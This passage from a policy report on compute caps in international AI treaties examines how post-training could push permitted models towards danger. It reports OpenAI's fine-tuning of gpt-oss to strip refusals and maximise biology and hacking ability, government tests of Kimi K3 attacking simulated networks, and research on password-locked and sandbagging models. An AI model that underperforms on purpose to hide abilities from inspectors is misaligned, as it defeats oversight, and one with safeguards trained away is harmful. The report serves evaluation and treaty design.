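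The researchers first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's most effective RL methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, with access to tools such as a web browser. For comparison, they tested OpenAI's o3 and, in biology, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

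In biology the scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The tuned model was slightly better overall than the other open-weight models. It scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests and about level with it on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. In cybersecurity the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

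Wallace and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the cybersecurity result. The released model had never refused these tasks, and it had already been trained extensively as an agent. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers also tried fine-tuning it on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and having it choose the best of several possible actions at each step. Neither method added more than four percentage points. METR had a similar experience with GPT-4. Once a leading developer has done ordinary post-training well, another team may find little left to gain in the short term. The result also suggests that distilling from a stronger model does not guarantee a large gain.

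Repeated attempts helped more. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles at least once given 367 attempts at each. They consider this many attempts feasible for a well-funded group searching for flaws in copies of software on its own machines, but a deterrent for attackers who need to stay unnoticed on a live system.

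For a treaty, the result is moderately reassuring. Gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much training compute as MIRI's proposed cap would allow, and it stayed below "High" under the best methods a leading company had in 2025. But the threshold may not have been far away, since OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. The study gives no value for G, because calculating it would require the training compute of o3 and the other comparison models.

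Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have fallen short of the model's maximum. Their training data were fairly small and left gaps, their tools were basic, and OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data, which an attacker could put back. (They found no sign that the filtering had made much difference: gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model that had seen twice as much biological data.)

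Part of OpenAI's case for releasing the model was that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that successive releases can each add little but together cross the danger line, so a treaty body can't rely on that argument.

### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

The AI company Thinking Machines followed part of OpenAI's method before it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. These versions gave no more help than existing open-weight models do. Four outside organisations also tested the model and reached similar conclusions in their own areas.

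The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the fine-tuning it describes only removed refusals. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) states more precisely that the altered versions were meant to estimate latent capability with the safeguards removed. That corresponds to step 1 of the procedure above, and a hidden project would go on to step 2, so the result is only weak evidence about G.

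That month, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another large model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

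The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field a month earlier. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

A short test could easily have missed that single success. If the true success rate is 10%, a team that stops after five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing only failures, while a project that makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, since it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the institutes described their results as preliminary and reported no attempt to improve Kimi K3 by fine-tuning, so a hidden project could probably do better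 with the same model.

In October 2026, Meta released the parameters of Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model met the company's thresholds for release and had received additional safety training. The announcement describes no test of what happens when somebody trains that safety behaviour away. None of these three accounts from 2026 describes using RL to maximise a dangerous ability, the part of OpenAI's study that a treaty body would most need to repeat.

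### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

When testers fail to find an ability, they usually can't tell whether the model lacks it or their methods were too weak. To separate the two, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to work at full strength if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). The score with the password shows the model's full ability, so testers can measure how close fine-tuning gets to it without the password. For example, if a locked model scores 60% with the password, and fine-tuning raises its score without the password from 10% to 55%, the fine-tuning has recovered nine-tenths of the hidden ability.

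A few good demonstrations were often enough to fully recover a locked ability. Training on one locked ability sometimes unlocked others as well, even ones with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked. They expect fine-tuning to be less reliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts.

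In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a lock that was harder to break. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning succeeded. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare a set of models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team couldn't reliably identify those models, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored them to full performance. The training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had underperformed on purpose. A treaty body can ignore this distinction because it needs to know a model's maximum ability in either case.

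A treaty gives governments a motive to use such locks. A state could lock a model before an inspection, and its hidden project would then need only the password to unlock it, with no chips for training. Inspectors could easily miss the hidden ability if they only prompted the model, but they would have a good chance of finding it by fine-tuning.

These experiments can establish only a limited amount about G, though. A locked model already has the ability, and a little training brings it out. A hidden project might spend months on RL to build up an ability that the model has only in part. Good results on locked models therefore give testers some confidence that they can find abilities a model already has, but much less confidence that they can predict what a long training run would add.

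### Safety buffers in company frameworks

AI companies face a smaller version of the treaty problem, because a model that passes a test today may become more dangerous as post-training improves. Davidson and colleagues propose their safety buffer for this reason. They recommend that companies test a model with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on its capabilities.

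Early company frameworks combined a buffer with a timetable for new tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months, to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. A 2024 revision extended the three-month interval to six months. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

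The interval between tests sets a minimum for the buffer. If a company tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that barely passes one test could have almost four times as much by the next. The warning level must therefore be at least four times lower than the dangerous level, and lower still if better fine-tuning could become available between tests.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has shorter intervals. METR wrote it to illustrate how a company could follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, not as its own recommendation. The imaginary company runs light tests at points such as each doubling of effective compute and the end of each post-training phase. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable released models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged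 since the last report. A treaty body would need to word this exception carefully, because a model with the same parameters can become more dangerous when somebody invents a better way to train it.

A company can also build the buffer into the pass mark. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic in 2023 counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the warning level reached if the model passed half of the tasks. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at these tasks half the time. The odds of success are 1 to 9 at 10% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so the buffer covers a ninefold improvement in the odds.

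Past gains give a rough comparison:

| Improvement | Success rate before and after | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, on METR's agent tasks | 5% to 30% | 8-fold |
| METR's further work on GPT-4 | 30% to 38% | 1.4-fold |
| GPT-4o to o1, graduate-level science questions | 48% to 77% | 3.6-fold |
| GPT-4o to o1, hard mathematics problems | 50% to 95% | 19-fold |

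A ninefold buffer would have covered most of these effects, but not the effect of reasoning training on mathematics. The comparison is loose because they are averages over many tasks rather than success rates on one. Still, it suggests that a buffer this size protects against routine refinements but may fail when a new method arrives.

A company needs a smaller buffer than a treaty does because it can respond after it releases a model. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer who serves a model over the internet can monitor how customers use it and block risky enhancements. The developer can also restrict access if a later test goes badly, so its buffer only has to last until the next test. But nobody can restrict a model whose parameters are public or already held by a hidden project. The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover every improvement in post-training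 for as long as the model is worth improving.

### From "we could not elicit it" to "nobody can"

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and that established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of the worst case. This has several causes, and a treaty body could do more about some than others.

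Chance is the easiest problem to deal with, because more attempts reduce the uncertainty and the number needed is predictable. Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, since a model with that rate would still fail all 41 times in one test out of 20. This calculation treats the tasks as equally difficult, which they surely are not.

Budget is a larger problem. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the seven-figure sum that OpenAI had in mind buys between 500,000 and 5 million chip-hours. A hidden project with 10,000 chips would use that in 2 to 21 days. Testers could partly make up for this by measuring how the score grows with spending. Suppose a tuned model reaches 48% for $1 million, each tenfold increase in spending has added 4 points, and the danger line is 60%. A state that spends $100 million would then reach about 56%, and one that spends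 $1 billion would reach the line. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, but earlier experiments with RL showed that a change in method can lift an apparent ceiling. It is still more informative than a statement that the testers tried hard and failed to reach the line.

Post-training methods invented after a test are much harder to allow for, as the arrival of reasoning training showed. Testers can repeat their work as methods improve, but drafters still have to widen the margin for future methods, based on past progress.

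Finally, each test covers only one of the models trained under a cap, and a hidden project might choose a different one. If 5% of the models at the cap could be pushed past the danger line, a treaty body that tests 20 of them at random has a 36% chance of missing every dangerous one. It would do better to test the strongest models in each field of concern.

Pretraining data add to this problem. Thinking Machines hypothesises that some dangerous knowledge, especially in biology, comes from particular documents rather than general reasoning, and cites early evidence that filtering out those documents lowers a model's scores on harmful tasks. If so, a test of a carefully filtered model would underestimate what a state could get from an unfiltered model of the same size. A treaty body could guard against this by training an unfiltered model at the cap for its own use, though some governments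 might object to such a model existing.

Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins that covered difficult steps in laboratory work, and a model could do well on them without being much help to someone building a weapon. The simulated network had no defenders, which probably made Kimi K3 look more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected company. A cap based on such tests might forbid models that pose little danger.

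### How tests could correct a cap

I think testing is still worthwhile despite these objections, because the alternative is to choose G from published gains on unrelated tasks. A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a team pushes one permitted model past the danger line, the cap is too high regardless of the team's budget or choice of model, provided that the test measures the right ability. If the tuned model performs like one trained with three times the compute of the danger point, the cap has to fall at least threefold.

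Testers can look for such results above the proposed cap as well as below it, because many larger models already exist. Suppose a treaty body applies the same worst-case training to existing models of different sizes. The smallest model to cross the danger line took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, while all those trained with up to 10^25 stay below it. This gives a direct estimate of the danger point divided by G, without the body having to know either number separately. That helps considerably, because the danger point was the most uncertain part of the calculation. Drafters would still have to allow for better algorithms. An estimate well above the existing cap would be a reason to raise the cap.

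Negative results can justify a higher cap too, to a degree that depends on how often the test would catch a dangerous model. In the earlier illustration, a cap of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP had a 5% chance of being too high. Suppose the treaty body tests models at that cap with a method that would detect the danger 80% of the time, and finds nothing. The remaining chance is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

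Without the test, drafters would have to lower the cap to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to keep the same level of risk, so the test allows a cap almost six times as high. If the method would detect the danger only half the time, a 2.6% chance of danger remains. A second team using the same methods would reduce that chance by less than these figures suggest, because it would tend to miss the same things.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for a real dangerous ability, but the experiments with locked models suggest how to begin. One team could hide abilities in a series of models, and the treaty body's testers could try to recover them without knowing which models were altered. The share they recover would be an upper estimate of the detection rate, since an ability that a hidden project must build through long training is harder to foresee than one already in the model.

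## How a margin shrinks and how caps would be revised

A test can show that today's permitted models are safe, but not where the cap should be in three years. Developers keep improving their training methods and data, so under a fixed cap permitted models move closer to the danger point even if everyone follows the rules. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025), which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. A treaty that had capped training compute at GPT-3's level in 2020 would have permitted both.

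### Estimates of the annual rate

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, assuming that software improves at a steady rate and that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The assumption about developers is clearly false, as Ho now acknowledges in Epoch AI's newsletter. Parker Whitfill, a critic, says the true rate of improvement might be as much as nine times slower.

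Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts progress among the models with the best algorithms at about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, estimates how quickly the training compute needed for each level of capability fell. He reports a median of 16-fold a year and expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

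Scher's figure describes how fast smaller models catch up with abilities that larger ones already have, which is the relevant rate if the dangerous ability already exists in a model above the cap. But the method depends on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this means the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

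Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The estimate includes post-training, for which there is little public data.

### Whether progress depends on scale

These rates come from a period when developers were also using more compute every year, which a cap would prevent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much this matters by training small models with and without the period's main inventions. Most inventions helped only a little, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the inventions together gave a measured factor of 7.9.

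The large exception was the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about what a typical notable model used in 2023, gives a gain of about 350-fold from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, but for less than 100-fold in small training runs. Much of the apparently steady progress therefore came from the Transformer's growing advantage as developers scaled up training.

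Under a fixed cap, that part of the progress would stop. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a hard cap would hold up better than earlier estimates implied. Using an earlier version of the same figures, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer, which was a one-time gain.

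However, the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested both data and model designs in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained the standard public model design of each year from 2019 to 2025 on the public data of each year, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

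Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre data. They also expect that their small runs missed gains that appear only at scale, and they did not study reinforcement learning. So a cap would probably slow progress, but nobody has measured by how much at 10^24 FLOP. Future progress might also be faster than past progress at any scale. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's point that AI systems could do much of the data work by trial and error, and MIRI's draft would leave existing AI systems in use.

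### Falling prices are a different quantity

Some published rates measure how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. That price falls when chips get cheaper, competition cuts profits, or developers build models that take less compute to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that one well-known price-based estimate, threefold a year, concerns the efficiency of running models and mainly reflects distillation.

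The price of running a model at a given level of capability can fall while the compute needed to train it rises. Suppose an older model with 70 billion parameters was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a newer model with the same score has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion. The newer model takes about a ninth as much compute per token to run, but it took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, compared with 5.9 × 10^23 for the older one. Drafters who treated the ninefold fall in running cost as algorithmic progress would lower the cap ninefold, even though the newer model took more compute to train.

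### How long a margin lasts

If the margin is M and the same compute becomes r times as effective each year, the margin lasts log M / log r years. A 100-fold margin lasts log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years if effectiveness triples each year, and 2 years if it grows tenfold each year.

| Source of the rate | Rate per year | Life of a 10-fold margin | Life of a 100-fold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
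| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| Ho's later guess, for Epoch AI | 10 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Scher's expectation, for MIRI | 20 | 9 months | 1.5 years |

These are the times until an ordinary developer can reach the danger point without exceeding the cap. A hidden project gets there sooner. If the worst-case gain G is 10, only a factor of 10 of a 100-fold margin is left for better algorithms, and that lasts 2.1 years at threefold a year or one year at tenfold. (The tenfold rate includes some post-training progress, which drafters should not count again in G.)

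A treaty could maintain its protection by lowering the cap every year. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP that falls threefold a year reaches 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years, and 16 H100s can do that much training in about a week. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

### Restricting research

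They propose slowing the progress itself. Article VIII of a closely related treaty text restricts research on better methods for creating frontier models, on training across scattered sites or consumer hardware, and on AI paradigms other than machine learning. It also restricts research on better AI chips and ways of making them. An international body would divide this research into a controlled category, which states must monitor and open to review, and a banned category, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish.

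MIRI's draft adds a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. The restriction covers data curation as well as algorithms, but not methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so people could still find better ways to use permitted models.

Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable partly because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. An inspector who found an unlisted method in a training run would have evidence of forbidden research.

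They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, and a ban might also face legal challenges. American law treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped the case.

If progress depends on scale, the need for a ban is weaker. A small secret laboratory would also find it harder to recognise a major invention, because the invention might look unimpressive in small experiments. But MIRI has reasons for a ban besides the steady annual gain. A single discovery could use up much of a margin with little warning. Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. And a paradigm other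 than deep learning might need so little compute that no cap would restrain it.

### Warnings and emergency changes

The draft also uses medium-sized training runs as a warning system. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty's technical body can then ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

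Declared runs would let the body measure progress directly. Suppose this year's best model trained with 10^23 FLOP does as well as last year's best with 4 × 10^23. Training has then become four times as efficient, and the cap should fall by the same factor. The body would need runs of several sizes, however, because an invention like the Transformer would show a smaller gain in a medium-sized run than in one at the cap. The body would also miss secret discoveries, since a state would keep them out of its declared runs.

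If the evidence is urgent, the body's Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto.

Thirty days is short compared with the normal pace of progress. If compute becomes three times as effective each year, it gains only 9% in thirty days, or 21% if it becomes ten times as effective. The emergency power is therefore most useful after a sudden discovery. The veto is a bigger problem, because if the two governments disagree, the old cap stays in force while the capability it permits keeps rising. Drafters could instead have the cap fall automatically every year unless the council votes to hold it.

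### Conditions for raising the cap

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend) and agree on which methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored AI project. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a treaty could turn such aims into conditions that the parties can check. The arms-control and environmental treaties he surveys offer little help, because none specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty and most mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave.

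Finke grades possible conditions by how accurately they track the risk, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. A fixed end date is easy to verify but does not track the risk, and developers who expect the treaty to end can prepare to expand. An absence of AI accidents is fairly easy to verify, but an opponent of relaxation could cause accidents on purpose, and a good record under the cap is weak evidence about larger models.

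Progress in safety research would track the risk best, but it is hard to define. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get a protected AI system to produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Treaty members who had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have raised the cap too early.

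Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could give four months' notice to withdraw because of extraordinary events, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

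Finke notes that a compute limit alone does not stop AI progress. Over five years, threefold annual progress compounds to 243-fold, and tenfold annual progress to 100,000-fold. Few margins could cover gains that large, so the parties would need a working procedure for lowering the cap years before they had one for raising it.

### Holding back software while hardware grows

Under Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China instead pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building computing capacity. In July 2026, Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of post-training gains, criticised this approach in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* over what would happen if the deal broke down.

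Computing capacity would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the scenario's estimate, every tenfold increase speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. A breakdown in 2033 would therefore lead to an explosion about 25 (5^2) times as fast, shortening a year-long process to two weeks. A breakdown in 2040 would lead to one about 600 times as fast, shortening the same process to less than a day.

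Companies could continue to research algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would ban the ones it judged too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms would add to the danger because a defector could adopt them all at once. If research improved algorithms threefold a year for five years and nobody used the results, the first state to break the rules would get a 243-fold gain. Since a ban on using techniques preserves a margin only while everyone obeys it, a ban on discovering them would leave less for a defector to use.

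Davidson raised the problem when he commented on a draft of the scenario, and he reports that the writers are well aware of it. The scenario relies on the threat of mutual destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where each country could destroy the other's. Chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival country.

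Davidson doubts that this would work. Detection or destruction might take days, by which time the defector could have finished its models or copied them elsewhere. He worries most that the other country would decide not to act. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Both would then fall back on chips in storage, and China's computing capacity would drop from about half of America's to a tenth.

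He leans towards the reverse plan of freezing hardware and letting software advance slowly. This would leave less for a defector to exploit. It would also be easier to undo, since governments can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. Forethought's work on scale-dependent algorithms gives another reason to doubt Plan A. As compute grows, such algorithms become more powerful and easier to notice, so a software pause becomes harder to maintain.

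Davidson acknowledges that the reverse plan has drawbacks. More compute lets developers gain capability from large models that reason in readable text, which is probably safer than gaining it from new designs whose reasoning nobody can read. Software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. He is unsure which plan is safer overall and thinks the scenario's authors are too.

### How long an agreement can last as compute grows

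*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their models, but compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The longer the agreement lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though the gap between their declared models has not changed.

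Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. If a cheat is caught in time, the race resumes. With a probability p of being caught, cheating is worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2,

which equals 2.5 when p is about 32%. Monitoring must reach this probability before the follower catches up, so it has to become more intensive as that time shrinks. Neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. At the assumed cost of monitoring, they reach this limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. According to Gan, the pause in *AI 2040* is supposed to last five years.

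The result changes a lot with the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also carry out the same verified safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months, it lasts only until month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

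Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration and took several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario. When he replaces his assumed risks of catastrophe with the scenario's much higher ones, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Even when cheating is deterred, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Given these assumptions, the dates are not forecasts, but the response time shrinks in every variant that has some at the start.

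This supports Davidson's case for freezing hardware, because in Gan's model the catch-up time shrinks only as compute grows. But the model leaves out new algorithms that both countries could use during the pause. Under Davidson's plan, such algorithms would keep arriving and some would reach hidden projects, so a cap on training compute would still have to fall.

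## The margins in published draft agreements

The caps proposed so far differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals from 2025, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, that would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP. They also list a cap of 10^25 FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. However, *Toward a Global Regime* mentions 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it would bring closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

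Three of the proposals also regulate smaller runs. The table's last column shows each cap multiplied by 90, the margin from the earlier worked example (a tenfold hidden gain and two years of threefold annual progress). With that margin, a cap is safe only if the danger point is at or above the figure shown.

| Proposal | Cap on training (FLOP) | Rule for post-training | Regulation of smaller runs | Danger point must be at least |
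|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban above 10^23 | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | 9 × 10^25 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25, as a commonly cited ceiling | None listed | None listed | 9 × 10^26 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Licence for changes that increase capability | Licence from 10^25 | 9 × 10^28 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | None listed | Licence from 10^25 | 9 × 10^28 |
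| *AI 2040* | Decided case by case | Decided case by case | Full openness of research | Depends on the decisions |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the resulting models were not yet dangerous, Scher and colleagues' cap passes this test with some margin. A cap of 10^27 FLOP passes only if models stay safe up to 180 times the compute of the largest 2025 run. The licences make this less worrying, because a regulator who refused every doubtful application would in effect lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP. But a regulator who approved a model of 9 × 10^26 FLOP would give any hidden project that obtained it a very strong start.

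Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also limit how fast a group of chips may calculate. The limits are 10^19 FLOP per second for Miotti and colleagues, or about 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and 10^20 for Aguirre. Dividing the cap by the speed gives the shortest time in which a legal cluster could reach the cap:

10^27 / 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years,

and 10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Inspectors would have that long to notice that somebody was misusing a permitted cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions 10^20 FLOP per second alongside its 10^25 FLOP, and a cluster of that speed could reach the total in 28 hours. A speed limit therefore protects a low cap only if drafters lower both together.

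*AI 2040* relies more on openness than on fixed numbers. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the two countries would let each other see all their AI research. If one disliked something, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Roughly, anyone could see what AI researchers see, such as training code and model designs, and run the same experiments, including fine-tuning.

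Such openness would make the worst-case gain G easier to estimate, because outsiders could measure how much further training adds to a permitted model. But it would also make G larger, because a hidden project could use the best post-training methods without having to develop them. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the deal contains no actual decision procedures. If so, the parties would have to argue about the margin again each time somebody proposed a new kind of training.

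### How Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues justify their cap by saying that they expect models below it to be safe with the algorithms of 2025 and want a buffer against better ones. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning more fully. Because nobody knows where the danger point lies, MIRI compares choosing a cap to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. It also notes that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

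MIRI calls the cap a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. It is also betting that runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor, will not be enough even with the results of illegal research. The hundredfold gap between the two thresholds is therefore itself a margin. If 10^24 FLOP is only just safe with the original algorithms and data, secret research would have to make training 100 times more efficient before an unmonitored run became dangerous.

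Neither document gives a figure for elicitation, and the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten lists none in the other proposals. MIRI lists the uncertain effects of post-training and extra inference compute among the weaknesses of FLOP thresholds. Scher and colleagues warn that an invention that made much better use of fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement. They also want the treaty's technical body to watch for new elicitation methods, such as a prompting method that makes an old model much better at an important test. They recognise the problem that G describes, but deal with it through general caution and later revision.

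Their cap is 500 times lower than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest runs, which looks like ample room for a hidden gain of 10 or even 100. However, MIRI imagined that the agreement would take effect one to two years after it wrote, and better algorithms use up part of the gap in the meantime:

| Annual progress in algorithms | Gap left after one year | Gap left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the estimate MIRI cites) | 167 | 56 |
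| 10-fold (Ho's later guess) | 50 | 5 |
| 20-fold (Scher's later expectation) | 25 | 1.25 |

At the rate that Scher himself later expected, two years of delay would leave almost nothing for hidden post-training.

The figure of 500 also depends on which models one compares with the cap. MIRI describes the cap as far lower than today's frontier models. Scher and colleagues describe it as slightly below the compute of some models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Both descriptions are accurate, because some developers got close to the frontier with about a hundredth of the compute of the largest runs. For a hidden project, the efficient models are the relevant comparison. gpt-oss-120B used only about 5 times the compute the cap allows, and threefold annual progress closes that gap in about a year and a half.

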